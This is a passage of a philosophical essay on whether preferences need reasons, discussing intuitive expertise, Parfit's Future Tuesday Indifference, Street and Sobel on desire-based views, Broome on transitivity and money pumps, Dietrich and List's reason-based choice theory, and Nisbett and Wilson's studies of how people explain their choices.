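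Even a perfect record of predictions can be worthless. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease.

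Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein had studied the successes of experts such as firefighters. They expected to disagree, but agreed that people should trust an intuition only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn those signs.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that certain infants were developing dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers later used these findings to train new nurses. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein think that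 nobody can learn to sense which shares will rise, because the price would already reflect any reliable public signs.

They also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt strongly that he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost useless, but the feeling didn't go away. Someone who is skilled at one task may also have no skill at a closely related one. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at detecting fraud.

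Kahneman and Klein hold that reliable signs must be specifiable in principle, even if the person using them doesn't know what they are. Ebels-Duggan claims that some reasons can never be fully stated. Both claims could be true despite the apparent conflict, because Kahneman and Klein are discussing predictions, such as whether an infant is ill, while Ebels-Duggan is discussing what makes a play or a person worth loving.

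### What the tests show about the two flats

Joan's sense that the neighbours in Mill Street will leave her in peace does fairly well on these tests. The state of a stairwell is probably some evidence of what the people who use it are like, and anyone who lives in a building soon learns how noisy it is. She has lived in many flats, though an experienced nurse has seen far more infants. If changing the smell makes no difference to her and her record is good, she has some grounds for thinking she has a tacit reason for her preference, unless Elm Street is just as quiet. Her feeling that she will still be happy there in ten years deserves less trust, because she has had little feedback about anything so distant and many things besides the flat will affect her happiness.

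The tests depend on a measure of success that is independent of the preference. Blood tests can show whether there is an infection, and noise levels can show whether a place is quiet. But if Joan wants a quiet life for its own sake, it is unclear what would show that she was right to want it. She could see whether she is satisfied after a few years, but she may have just got used to it, and someone who had chosen a lively street might be equally satisfied. Using satisfaction as the measure also assumes that satisfaction is what makes a life worth wanting, which is part of the dispute.

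Asking other people who love quiet wouldn't settle the matter either. Klein and his colleagues often identify experts by asking their peers, but this works only if the peers' opinion reflects objective success, such as putting out fires with less damage. People who agree about how to live may share an insight or a prejudice. Changing the features of Joan's life one at a time could show what she values in it, and she might discover that she wants solitude and doesn't mind noise. But this couldn't show whether solitude is worth wanting, so these tests can't tell her whether her final preference has a tacit reason or is brute.

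## Whether a preference can be irrational in its content

Even if Joan finds out what she wants for its own sake, she may still wonder whether it is worth wanting. Hume's followers think there is nothing more to find out, because reason can correct only mistakes about facts or means. To refute them, a critic needs an example of a preference that involves no such mistake but is still irrational because of what is preferred.

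In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit imagines a man who cares about his own future suffering in the usual way, except when it will come on a Tuesday. The man would rather have agony next Tuesday than mild pain on any other day. Parfit first described the case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he added that once Tuesday arrives, the man cares in the normal way about what is happening to him.

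No false belief explains this. The man knows that pain on a Tuesday will be just as painful and just as much his own, and he regards Tuesday as only a calendar convention. His preferences can also be consistent, at least while he is making plans. Suppose on a Monday he adds up the pain each plan would bring on every later day except Tuesdays, and prefers the plan with the lowest total. Because he ranks the plans by a single number, he will never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

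Parfit still thinks the man's preference is irrational, because an ordeal's being much more painful is a strong reason not to prefer it, and its falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

Most people care more about the near future, so someone might prefer an hour of agony tomorrow to an hour of mild pain now. Parfit allows that a person might have some reason to care less about an ordeal because it is further away. But he thinks the difference between agony and mild pain heavily outweighs a delay of one day, so this preference is also irrational, though less so.

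Parfit accepts that some odd attitudes to pain might be rational. Someone may, for example, prefer the more painful of two ordeals because she thinks she deserves punishment or wants to strengthen her will.

### The agony argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit used a similar case to argue that desire-based views are false. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, notes that this is the only one of Parfit's arguments against such views that Parfit called decisive. It runs roughly as follows:

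1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. On a desire-based view, a person has a reason now to do something only if it would serve a desire that she has now, or would have now if she knew the facts and deliberated well.
3. A person could know that agony awaits her, deliberate well, and still have no present desire that avoiding it would serve.
4. So, by steps 2 and 3, a desire-based view implies that this person has no reason to avoid the agony.
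5. But by step 1 she does have a reason, so desire-based views are false.

Parfit accepts all three steps. The philosopher Sharon Street, who defends the man in Parfit's example, rejects step 1. Sobel accepts step 1 and grants step 2 for the sake of argument, but rejects step 3.

Parfit argued that step 3 is possible even though nobody is in agony unless she badly wants it to stop. A person will want this when the time comes, but she may not care about it beforehand. His more realistic example is a smoker who doesn't care about her distant future, and wouldn't start to care if she thought it over. Lung cancer would frustrate many desires she would have then, but she doesn't have those desires now.

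Parfit's own account of pain is surprisingly close to Hume. He held that having a sensation one dislikes is bad, but that no sensation is bad in itself. Sobel suggests that this dislike is a kind of desire. Parfit denied it, partly because people can want things in the future but can dislike only what they are feeling now. Sobel answers that some desires might also be limited to the present. If he is right, a desire-based view can easily explain why someone in agony has a reason to end it. Such a view has more difficulty explaining why, the day before, she had a reason to avoid it.

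Better information would usually be enough to make people care about their future pain. Sobel quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who said people neglect a future pain because it is "foreseen but not fore felt". If the smoker had an accurate impression of what lung cancer is like, she would probably start to care. But Sidgwick thought some possible people would remain indifferent even then, and Sobel accepts this.

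He therefore adds a requirement for deliberating well, which he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle. If a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help make that happen. The smoker will have a reason to want healthy lungs, so she has a reason to protect them today. The man in Parfit's example will have a reason on Tuesday to escape the pain, so on Monday he has a reason not to arrange it.

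Parfit would say that no desire-based view can include such a requirement. Michael Smith argued that the man draws an arbitrary distinction between Tuesdays and other days, and that his desires would be more coherent without it. Parfit replied that the distinction is arbitrary only if an ordeal's painfulness gives people a reason to care about it and its date does not. That would be a claim about what is worth caring about, which desire-based views have to avoid.

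Sobel's principle doesn't require any such claim. It requires people to take account of whatever they will care about, and it requires nothing of them until they care about something. He compares it to the requirements that people take the means to their ends and that their preferences not run in a circle, which followers of Hume have usually accepted. If Parfit still insisted that the view was no longer desire-based, Sobel would give up the name and keep the view, since all reasons would still come from concerns that people have no reason to have.

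This seems a good reply to the agony argument, though the principle needs some limits. Suppose a woman knows that she will become vicious and want to torture people. It is hard to believe that this future desire already gives her a reason to buy torture equipment. Sobel calls such cases difficult and sets them aside.

Parfit also complained more broadly that desire-based views "are built on sand", since their chains of reasons end in desires that nobody has a reason to have. He pointed out that Hume, in tracing a man's desire for exercise back to his hatred of pain, wrote that something must be "desirable on its own account". Parfit thought Hume should have written "desired", because to call something desirable is to say that it has features that give people reasons to want it. This may show that Hume was careless, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about where the chain ends. If Kriegel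 is right that desires are justified by default, the chain can safely end in a desire.

### Street's defence of the man

Street denies that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values and the facts. Someone with very different values could therefore have very different reasons. Her opponents reply with what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, imaginary people whose values are bizarre but contain no inconsistency or factual error. It seems absurd that these people have reasons to do what they want.

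Street thinks it seems absurd that eccentrics have the reasons their values imply because philosophers describe these people in a sentence or two, and readers fill in the rest from ordinary human psychology. She recommends imagining them accurately and in detail. An eccentric may then become intelligible, and it is no longer hard to believe that he has those reasons. Or we may find that the description doesn't fit any coherent person.

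There are two ways to fill in the details of Parfit's example. In the first, the man is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, but cares about it once Tuesday arrives. On Monday he books an operation without anaesthetic for the next day, to save himself a slight ache on Wednesday. At midnight he is horrified and tries to cancel it. If he foresaw this on Monday, he may have locked himself in the clinic. Street points out that he is in conflict with himself, so it is unclear whose values we should consult. Richard Chappell, in the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), says it is almost as if a new agent took over the man's body every Tuesday. If so, the Monday man may be wronging someone else rather than acting irrationally about his own life.

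On the second reading, the man is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he is feeling it. Street calls him Indy and suggests that he might have a strange evolutionary history that makes his psychology change in cycles. Every Tuesday he becomes detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while walking on hot coals. He is then sensible to book the operation for a Tuesday, much as other people wait for the anaesthetic to work before having a tooth out.

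Chappell objects that Indy doesn't have the preference Parfit described. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His preference therefore seems to respond to how pain affects him, not to the date. Parfit stipulated that pain on Tuesdays would be just as painful, so Street makes the man intelligible partly by changing the example.

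Chappell proposes a third version, in which the man's psychology is the same all week and his indifference depends on his thinking of a day as Tuesday. On a Tuesday that he mistook for Wednesday, pain would feel as bad to him as ever. Chappell then offers him two options. Experimenters can wait until Tuesday, convince him that it is Wednesday, and make him suffer intensely. Or they can wait until Wednesday and make him suffer moderately. If he takes the second option, he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he takes the first, Chappell thinks he is plainly irrational.

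This shows that Street's two versions aren't the only possibilities. But Chappell's judgment about the man who takes the first option relies on intuition, and Street could say that nobody should trust their intuitions about a creature so unlike themselves.

Sobel's principle gives a more satisfying answer than either of them. The man in the first version will mind the pain on Tuesday, so he has a reason to avoid it. Indy won't mind it, so he has no such reason. The man in Chappell's version will mind it only because he is wrong about the date, but he will dislike how the pain feels, and he won't be wrong about that. So he too has a reason to avoid it. These verdicts seem right, and they don't require any claim about which days or sensations are worth caring about. But they mean that a person can have a reason that his present values don't support, which Street would reject.

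### The scratched finger

We can apply Street's method to Hume's man, who would rather have the whole world destroyed than his finger scratched. Most readers probably picture an ordinary man who has friends and plans, and who has scratched his fingers many times before. The end of the world would frustrate almost everything such a man wants, so his preference looks more like a fit of temper than a considered judgement. Concern for his finger can't explain the preference either, since the finger would be destroyed too.

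To make him coherent, we have to suppose that he cares more about avoiding a scratch than about his friends or his weekend, and that he acts accordingly, for example by wearing thick gloves and staying away from cats. Perhaps a scratch causes him worse pain than anyone else has ever felt. His preference would then make sense, but he would be more like someone trying to escape torture than like the man most readers had in mind. Or he may think his unbroken skin is sacred, like a believer who would accept any disaster rather than commit sacrilege. If nothing like this is true of him, it is hard to be sure that we have imagined a possible person.

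Hume's man, however, is a harder case for Street than the man in Parfit's example. Imagining Indy in detail removed the suffering that had made his choice seem irrational. But the objection to the preference of Hume's man seems to be that everyone else would die, and this remains true however we describe him.

Sobel's principle doesn't help here. If the world ended instantly, the man would have no later concerns to take into account, and the principle doesn't cover other people's concerns. Sobel mentions this difference himself when he contrasts his principle with a requirement to help people in distress.

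Hume denied only that the preference is contrary to reason, so he could still condemn the man. He thought moral judgements come from feelings of approval and disapproval, and he could say that anyone who felt for the victims would find the preference monstrous.

### A coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer, and who has no false beliefs or conflicting desires. Such a person seems conceivable, and on Street's view he has most reason to torture people. The real emperor presumably also wanted admiration and a long life, so even by his own standards he had reason to restrain his cruelty, which helped to get him murdered.

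Street's claim about Caligula is harder to accept than Kriegel's about Kambanda, because she can't say that other reasons outweigh Caligula's. On her view, all his reasons come from his own values. She suggests that we should distinguish moral reasons from what a person has most reason to do overall. Even if morality forbids torture, it may not follow that Caligula has most reason to stop.

Street's view leaves us free to stop Caligula and to hate what he does. Bernard Williams made a similar point about a man who treats his wife badly and has no desire that treating her better would serve. Williams thought we can call this man selfish and brutal even if he has no reason to change. But on Street's view, we can't say that Caligula has overlooked anything. If one of his victims asked whether he could see how much it hurt, he could truthfully say yes, and Street would have to say that there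 was nothing else for him to see. Many people will find this incredible, because they think the victim's pain is a reason for him to stop and that he fails to respond to that reason.

Gibbard also described a woman with anorexia who would rather starve to death than weigh enough to live, and whose preference is fully informed and coherent. Real patients usually want many things that the illness prevents, and starvation affects how people think, so Street can agree that they have strong reasons to eat. The imaginary woman has no such conflicting desires. Sobel's principle gives her a reason to avoid the hunger she will suffer. It gives her no reason to live the years she would lose, since she won't be there to want them, though her friends would surely think those years matter.

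Parfit can say that both Caligula and this woman ignore strong reasons. But he has to hold that these reasons apply to any possible creature, whatever it values. Like Scanlon, he declined to explain reasons in other terms. Street had already raised a difficulty for such views in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has influenced what people value. For example, people who cared about their children left more descendants, whether or not children are objectively worth caring about. If there are truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have led people to them.

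This argument makes it less safe to infer that Caligula has a reason to stop just because it seems so obvious to us, though it doesn't show that he has none.

### Strange, contrary to reasons, or irrational

Someone who says that a preference makes no sense may mean only that it is strange, that there are stronger reasons against it than for it, or that the person is irrational to have it. According to Parfit, the last two differ because reasons depend on the facts, whereas rationality depends on what the person believes. He reserves "irrational", like "wicked", for extreme cases, in which a person's own beliefs, if true, would give her clear and strong reasons against the preference.

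A preference can be open to one of these charges and not the others. Someone who loves the squeal of chalk on a blackboard is strange, but nothing counts against enjoying it. Putting off a small pain when that means a worse one later isn't strange, but it is often contrary to the person's reasons. On Parfit's view, Williams's man who mistakes petrol for gin has a preference that is contrary to his reasons but not irrational.

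Being useful to have doesn't make a preference rational. Parfit says that if he knew he would be tortured tomorrow, he might be better off wanting it, because he could then look forward to it. This would give him a reason to make himself want it, if he could, but it wouldn't make torture worth wanting.

Parfit and Street disagree about less than it seems. Both can agree that Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays are strange. If "irrational" means incoherent, they can also agree that Caligula isn't irrational, since Gibbard stipulated that he is coherent. Parfit calls such people irrational because he thinks they ignore clear and strong reasons, so his disagreement with Street is about whether they have those reasons.

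Even this disagreement is fairly narrow in the case of future Tuesdays. Parfit and Sobel both think that a man who will mind the pain has a reason to avoid it. They differ only about whether the reason comes from what agony is like or from his later wish to escape it. The dispute is much wider when other people will suffer and the agent will never care, or when he won't be alive to regret what he has lost.

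Joan's preference for Mill Street isn't even strange, and nothing she knows about the flat counts heavily against it. Suppose she learned that its lead pipes would give her a long and painful illness, and she still wanted to live there just as much. Parfit would say she had a strong reason not to want to live there. Sobel would agree, because Joan would mind the illness when it came. Sharon Street would probably agree too, since the illness might stop Joan finishing her translation.

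## Whether consistent preferences already depend on reasons

Many philosophers think a single preference needs no reason, but still require a person's preferences to be consistent with one another. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome calls these philosophers moderate Humeans. They agree with extreme Humeans that no preference is irrational by itself, but think some combinations of preferences are irrational. For example, if Joan wants to arrive early and doesn't care how she travels, it is irrational for her to prefer the slower train.

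Moderate Humeans also require preferences to be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Broome argued that nobody can say what transitivity requires without saying which preferences are reasonable. He therefore rejected the view that it concerns only how preferences fit together, on which Joan could apparently satisfy it without having a reason for any of her preferences.

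### The money pump

The usual argument for transitivity is that someone whose preferences run in a circle can lose money for nothing. Suppose Joan is also considering a flat in Bell Street. She prefers Mill Street to Elm Street, Bell Street to Mill Street, and Elm Street to Bell Street. She has reserved the flat in Elm Street, and an agent charges £10 to change a reservation. Joan pays £10 to switch from Elm Street to Mill Street, another £10 to switch to Bell Street, and another £10 to switch back to Elm Street. She now has the flat she started with and £30 less. If the loss doesn't change her preferences, the agent can charge her for the same three changes again.

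Joan might see what the agent is doing and refuse to trade, or she might never meet such an agent. The argument also shows only that her preferences could lose her money, and an attitude can have bad consequences without being irrational. For example, an honest person might lose her job because she believes her employer is a crook.

The argument also depends on what a preference is. According to Yasgur's *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences* (2011), the economist Michael Mandler points out that the argument treats preferences as judgements about what would make a person better off. Decision theorists usually assume that preferences are complete as well as transitive, so that a person always prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. They often defend completeness by pointing out that people will always choose if the alternative is bad enough. Joan would choose between translating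 and law if she would otherwise have to work in a sewer, but her choice wouldn't show that she judged either career to be better. Mandler concludes that no single notion of preference supports both completeness and transitivity.

Amartya Sen had raised a related problem for Paul Samuelson, who wanted economists to infer preferences from choices without saying anything about people's minds. Samuelson assumed that someone who chooses x when she could have had y won't choose y on another occasion when she could have had x. Sen replied that this assumption has no justification unless the choices reflect some attitude. If Joan would take the Mill Street flat on Monday and the Elm Street flat on Tuesday, her choices conflict only if she has a lasting preference for one of them. So anyone who requires consistency must think that preferences are more than patterns of choice. But preferences could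 still be feelings that nobody has a reason for, as Hume thought.

### Maurice's holidays

Broome's argument, which he reprinted in *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), concerns a man called Maurice who is deciding how to spend a holiday. If the choice is between Rome and mountaineering in the Alps, Maurice prefers Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. If it is between Rome and staying at home, he prefers to stay at home, because sightseeing bores him. But if it is between home and mountaineering, he prefers mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. Writing "≻" for "is preferred to", his preferences seem to run in a circle:

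home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

Maurice doesn't seem irrational, though. He can say that there are two ways of staying at home, and that only one of them is cowardly. Let home₁ be staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, and home₂ be staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. The circle then becomes a line:

home₁ ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home₂

The trouble is that anyone can use this defence. Joan could say that having the Elm Street flat instead of the one in Bell Street is different from having it instead of the one in Mill Street. If she describes every flat by the flat she turned down, she has six options and three preferences:

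- Mill instead of Elm ≻ Elm instead of Mill
- Bell instead of Mill ≻ Mill instead of Bell
- Elm instead of Bell ≻ Bell instead of Elm

Transitivity applies only where two preferences share an option. No two of these preferences do, so Joan's preferences don't violate it. If people may redescribe their options without limit, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of choices between pairs.

Transitivity still requires Maurice to prefer home₁ to home₂, since home₁ is at the top of his ranking and home₂ is at the bottom. But nobody could offer him that choice, because Rome is the only alternative in one case and mountaineering is the only alternative in the other. Broome calls a preference of this kind nonpractical. If people may have any nonpractical preferences they like, they can always have the ones that transitivity requires.

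Broome concludes that transitivity can limit what people choose only if rationality sometimes requires them to be indifferent. Suppose that which flat Joan turned down gives her no reason to care more or less about the flat she gets. She should then be indifferent between the two versions of each flat. Writing "~" for indifference, we can join her three preferences together again:

Elm instead of Bell ≻ Bell instead of Elm ~ Bell instead of Mill ≻ Mill instead of Bell ~ Mill instead of Elm ≻ Elm instead of Mill ~ Elm instead of Bell

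The line begins and ends with the same option, so Joan's preferences are inconsistent after all. Maurice escapes this result if a person can reasonably prefer to avoid cowardice.

Moderate Humeans cannot easily say that Joan must be indifferent between two options, because that would make it irrational to prefer either one, and they think that no preference is irrational by itself. If they accept that rationality sometimes requires indifference, they agree with Parfit that it limits what people may prefer. If they don't, their requirement of consistency no longer rules out any choices, and they become extreme Humeans.

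Even if Broome is right, Joan doesn't need a reason for every preference. His argument requires only that she not distinguish between options when no difference between them could make it reasonable to prefer one. The Mill Street and Elm Street flats differ in many ways that a person might reasonably care about, so the argument doesn't count against her preferring the Mill Street flat without being able to say why.

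### What a moderate Humean can reply

A moderate Humean might say that people's own attitudes determine which options count as different. Maurice would be ashamed to stay at home after turning down the Alps, but not after turning down Rome, so for him staying at home is a different option in each case. If Joan doesn't care which flat she turned down, Elm Street is the same option for her in both choices, and her preferences do run in a circle. On this view she is inconsistent by her own standards, and showing this requires no claim about what she ought to care about.

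Broome answers that Humeans have difficulty explaining what a nonpractical preference is. If preferences are dispositions to choose, there seems to be no fact about whether Maurice prefers one way of staying at home to the other, because he could never choose between them. Humeans also can't give the natural explanation, that he judges one to be worse, because they don't think preferences are judgements.

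However, Hume thought of passions as things people feel, and people can show their feelings in ways other than their choices. Maurice might blush when his climbing friends ask about his holiday, for example, or lie about how he spent it. Either reaction could show that he minds one way of staying at home more than the other. This seems to me the best reply to Broome. A person could then have Joan's pattern of choices without being inconsistent, provided she minded which flat she had turned down. But most people don't mind this, so transitivity would still rule out that pattern for them.

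The money pump works in a similar way. Suppose Maurice pays to exchange a holiday at home for mountaineering, and then pays to exchange mountaineering for Rome. If someone offers to exchange Rome for a holiday at home, he may refuse because he would then be staying at home after turning down mountaineering, which is a reason to stop trading that Joan doesn't have.

A defender of decision theory could add that its axioms apply to options whose descriptions already include everything that matters to the person, and were never meant to show which descriptions are legitimate. So an economist who lists only three holidays for Maurice has left something out. This is a fair defence, but it means that we can't use the axioms to show that anyone is inconsistent until we know what matters to her.

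Someone could also accept Broome's argument and become an extreme Humean. Hume himself may have been one. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) mentions the economist Robert Sugden's view that Hume required even less of a rational person than modern economists do. An extreme Humean can still warn Joan that she is about to lose £30, and Joan may want to keep the money. But he can't say that her preferences are irrational.

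### Reasoning from one preference to another

In a later paper, *Reasoning with Preferences?* (2006), Broome discussed how a person can come to satisfy transitivity, if rationality requires it. Suppose Joan prefers Mill Street to Elm Street and Elm Street to Bell Street, but has no preference yet between Mill Street and Bell Street. She might notice this and conclude that rationality requires her to prefer Mill Street to Bell Street. But this conclusion is a belief about her preferences, and she could hold it without acquiring the preference.

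She could instead reason directly about the flats: "Rather Mill Street than Elm Street, and rather Elm Street than Bell Street, so rather Mill Street than Bell Street." If her preferences are judgements about which flat is better, this is an ordinary inference, like inferring that Ann is taller than Carl because Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl. If they are only feelings of attraction, it is less clear that she is inferring anything. She might think about Bell Street and Mill Street together and find that Bell Street attracts her more.

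In that case, Joan can remove the circle and become consistent by giving up any one of her three preferences, and transitivity doesn't determine which. To choose, she would probably have to think about what the flats are like. So an inconsistent person may need reasons to become consistent without choosing arbitrarily, even if a consistent person doesn't need them.

### Preferences built from properties

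Standard decision theory takes a person's preferences among fully described outcomes as given. New information can change which uncertain prospect she prefers, but not how she ranks the outcomes themselves. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) propose that these rankings come from the person's reasons and can change when her reasons do.

In their theory, every option has certain properties, and at any time some properties motivate the person and others don't. For example, someone who used to choose food for its rich taste may care only about whether it is healthy after she has had gallstones. The set of properties that motivate her at a given time is her motivational state, *M*. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties against one another. To find out which of two options she prefers, we list the motivating properties that each option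 has and see which list she ranks higher:

she likes *x* at least as much as *y* in state *M* if and only if {properties in *M* that *x* has} ≥ {properties in *M* that *y* has}

Here "≥" means that the weighing relation ranks the first set at least as high as the second. Dietrich and List show that a person's preferences have this structure if they satisfy two axioms:

1. If two options have exactly the same motivating properties, the person is indifferent between them.
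2. If more properties come to motivate her, and neither of two options has any of the new ones, her preference between those two options stays the same.

The second axiom implies, for example, that someone who starts to care whether there is Bordeaux at dinner won't change her preference between two dinners without wine.

The theorem assumes that the person's preferences are complete and transitive in each motivational state. It also assumes that if two sets of properties could each motivate her, then so could the set of properties they have in common. Given these assumptions, her preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation produces them in every motivational state. Changes in her preferences then come only from changes in what motivates her.

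Suppose that the Mill Street flat is quiet, the Elm Street flat is sunny, and both have a balcony. Joan likes quiet more than sun, but if she thinks about the balcony, she would rather be able to sit on it in the sun. Her weighing relation could be:

{sunny, balcony} > {quiet, balcony} > {balcony} > {quiet} > {sunny} > {}

where {} is the empty set. Any combination of the three properties might motivate her, so there are eight possible states:

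| What motivates Joan | Mill Street has | Elm Street has | Joan prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | {} | {} | neither |
| balcony | {balcony} | {balcony} | neither |
| quiet | {quiet} | {} | Mill Street |
| sun | {} | {sunny} | Elm Street |
| quiet, sun | {quiet} | {sunny} | Mill Street |
| quiet, balcony | {quiet, balcony} | {balcony} | Mill Street |
| sun, balcony | {balcony} | {sunny, balcony} | Elm Street |
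| quiet, sun, balcony | {quiet, balcony} | {sunny, balcony} | Elm Street |

Joan prefers Mill Street when only quiet and sun motivate her, but she prefers Elm Street once the balcony also motivates her, although both flats have one. So a property that two options share can affect which of them a person prefers, even though it isn't by itself a reason to prefer either. The second axiom allows this because it applies only to new properties that neither option has.

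Dietrich and List also describe a simpler case in which each property has a fixed weight and people add up the weights. If quiet had a weight of 3 for Joan, sun 2 and a balcony 5, Mill Street would score 8 and Elm Street 7 when all three motivated her. If the balcony stopped motivating her, both scores would fall by 5 and Mill Street would still be ahead, so the balcony could never change her preference. The general theory doesn't require reasons to add up like this.

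### What the theorem leaves unexplained

The theorem doesn't show that consistent preferences depend on reasons. It assumes that the person's preferences are transitive in each state, so it can't explain why they should be. It also concerns only motivating reasons, which need not be good ones.

The theorem is even compatible with a brute preference. Suppose the only properties that motivate Joan are "being the flat in Mill Street" and "being the flat in Elm Street", and her weighing relation ranks the first higher. Her preferences then satisfy both axioms, but saying she prefers the Mill Street flat because it is the flat in Mill Street gives no reason for her preference. Any complete and transitive ranking could be represented this way by giving each option its own property.

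Dietrich and List discuss the related worry that their theory could explain any behaviour at all. They answer that the theory makes predictions when we add an assumption about what can motivate people. For example, if no more than three properties can motivate someone at once, there are only 2³ = 8 sets of motivating properties that an option could have, so she can't rank nine options without a tie. This prediction comes from the added assumption as much as from the axioms.

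The same problem arises with an apparent counterexample to the second axiom. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. Thinking about Bordeaux gives him a more sophisticated attitude to food, and he now prefers the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List reply that another property, having sophisticated food, must also have begun to motivate him. This is plausible, but Maurice made the same kind of move when he distinguished two ways of staying at home. If we can always suppose that some further property has begun to motivate the person, the axiom rules out nothing.

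The first axiom may still help moderate Humeans answer Broome, because under it a person's indifference depends on what motivates her, not on what ought to motivate her. If it doesn't matter to Joan which flat she turned down, she will be indifferent between the two versions of Elm Street. A Humean can say this without claiming that any preference is unreasonable.

A weighing relation can also contain a circle that doesn't appear in the person's preferences. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, a Hummer is fast and big, a Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and a hybrid is big and environmentally friendly. A buyer ranks speed alone above size alone, size above environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness above speed. In any one motivational state, his preferences among the three cars are still transitive. The circle appears only if different comparisons make him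 think about different properties:

- When he compares the Beetle with the hybrid, he thinks about speed and size, and prefers the Beetle.
- When he compares the hybrid with the Hummer, he thinks about speed and the environment, and prefers the hybrid.
- When he compares the Hummer with the Beetle, he thinks about size and the environment, and prefers the Hummer.

This suggests another account of Maurice, in which he thinks about cowardice only when he has to choose between home and the Alps. His preferences would then change from one choice to the next, but they would not be circular at any one time. He might also pay for all three exchanges, as Joan did.

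Most importantly, the theorem doesn't explain why a person has one weighing relation and not another. *Where do preferences come from?* allows that she may not be directly aware of this relation. Dietrich and List say we can interpret it either as judgements that some combinations of properties are better than others, or only as dispositions to prefer some combinations to others. The theorem is true on either interpretation, so it doesn't help us choose between Hume's view and the value-based view.

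The psychologist Daniel Osherson and the philosopher Scott Weinstein leave a similar gap in their logic of reasons. In *Preference Based on Reasons* (2012), they represent each reason by a scale on which a person measures imagined situations. For example, someone thinking of buying a fire alarm imagines her home with and without one, then compares the two for safety and for cost. Preferences on any one scale are transitive because they depend on comparing numbers. The logic also includes an overall scale, but it doesn't determine how the separate scales contribute to it.

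How a person combines her reasons can change what she prefers. Suppose she is deciding whether to buy an alarm for her home. With the alarm, her home scores 9 for safety and 2 for money, and without it, 4 for safety and 5 for money. If she averages the scores, she should buy the alarm, because 5.5 is more than 4.5. If she judges each situation by its lower score, she should not, because 2 is less than 4. Osherson and Weinstein note that how people combine reasons seems largely hidden from introspection. So a person might be able to list all her reasons and still not know how they produced her preference.

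Both theories can describe good reasons as well as motivating ones. Dietrich and List suggest replacing the properties that motivate a person with those that ought to motivate her, and her preferences with those she ought to have. A person can then be motivated by the right properties and still weigh them badly. But the theorem doesn't determine which properties are right or how anyone should weigh them.

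This can help Joan and her friend find out what they disagree about. The friend may not have thought about the balcony, or he may have thought about it and still rank quiet above sun. If he asks why Joan ranks them the other way, she might say that sitting in the sun is pleasant and helps her work. These are two more properties, and he can ask why she gives them so much weight, so the regress of reasons starts again.

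## What experiments show about giving reasons

When a friend asks Joan why she gives the balcony so much weight, she will probably come up with an answer, because people usually do. Psychologists have studied whether such answers are true, whether giving them improves people's choices, and what happens when people run out of them.

### Explaining a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. A similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found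 a bias towards the right.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box. When asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. But for some answers, far more students reported an influence than the pairs could have affected, so even those who named the right cause may have been guessing.

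Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using general ideas about what causes what. If Joan likes a quiet flat, she may infer that she likes it for its quiet, because people generally like quiet. This often gives the right answer, but it fails when the real cause is hard to notice or seems unlikely, like the position of a pair of stockings.

However, the people who chose the stockings may not have given false reasons. Position helps to explain why a shopper picked the last pair, but she never treated it as a reason to prefer that pair. If she looked at the pairs from left to right and the last one seemed finer, "it seemed finer" may correctly report her motivating reason. She would be wrong about the stockings, which were identical, and would not know why one pair seemed finer. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, similarly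 argue that position probably affected choices through the order in which people inspected the stockings.

The participants in a third study, who watched an interview with a teacher, are harder to defend. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act cold and intolerant. His appearance, accent and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most of the first group found them attractive and most of the second found them irritating. The second group said that these features had made them like the teacher less, when in fact their dislike of him had made the features irritating. Joan could make the same mistake by saying she likes the flat for its stairwell, when she likes the stairwell only because she already likes the flat.

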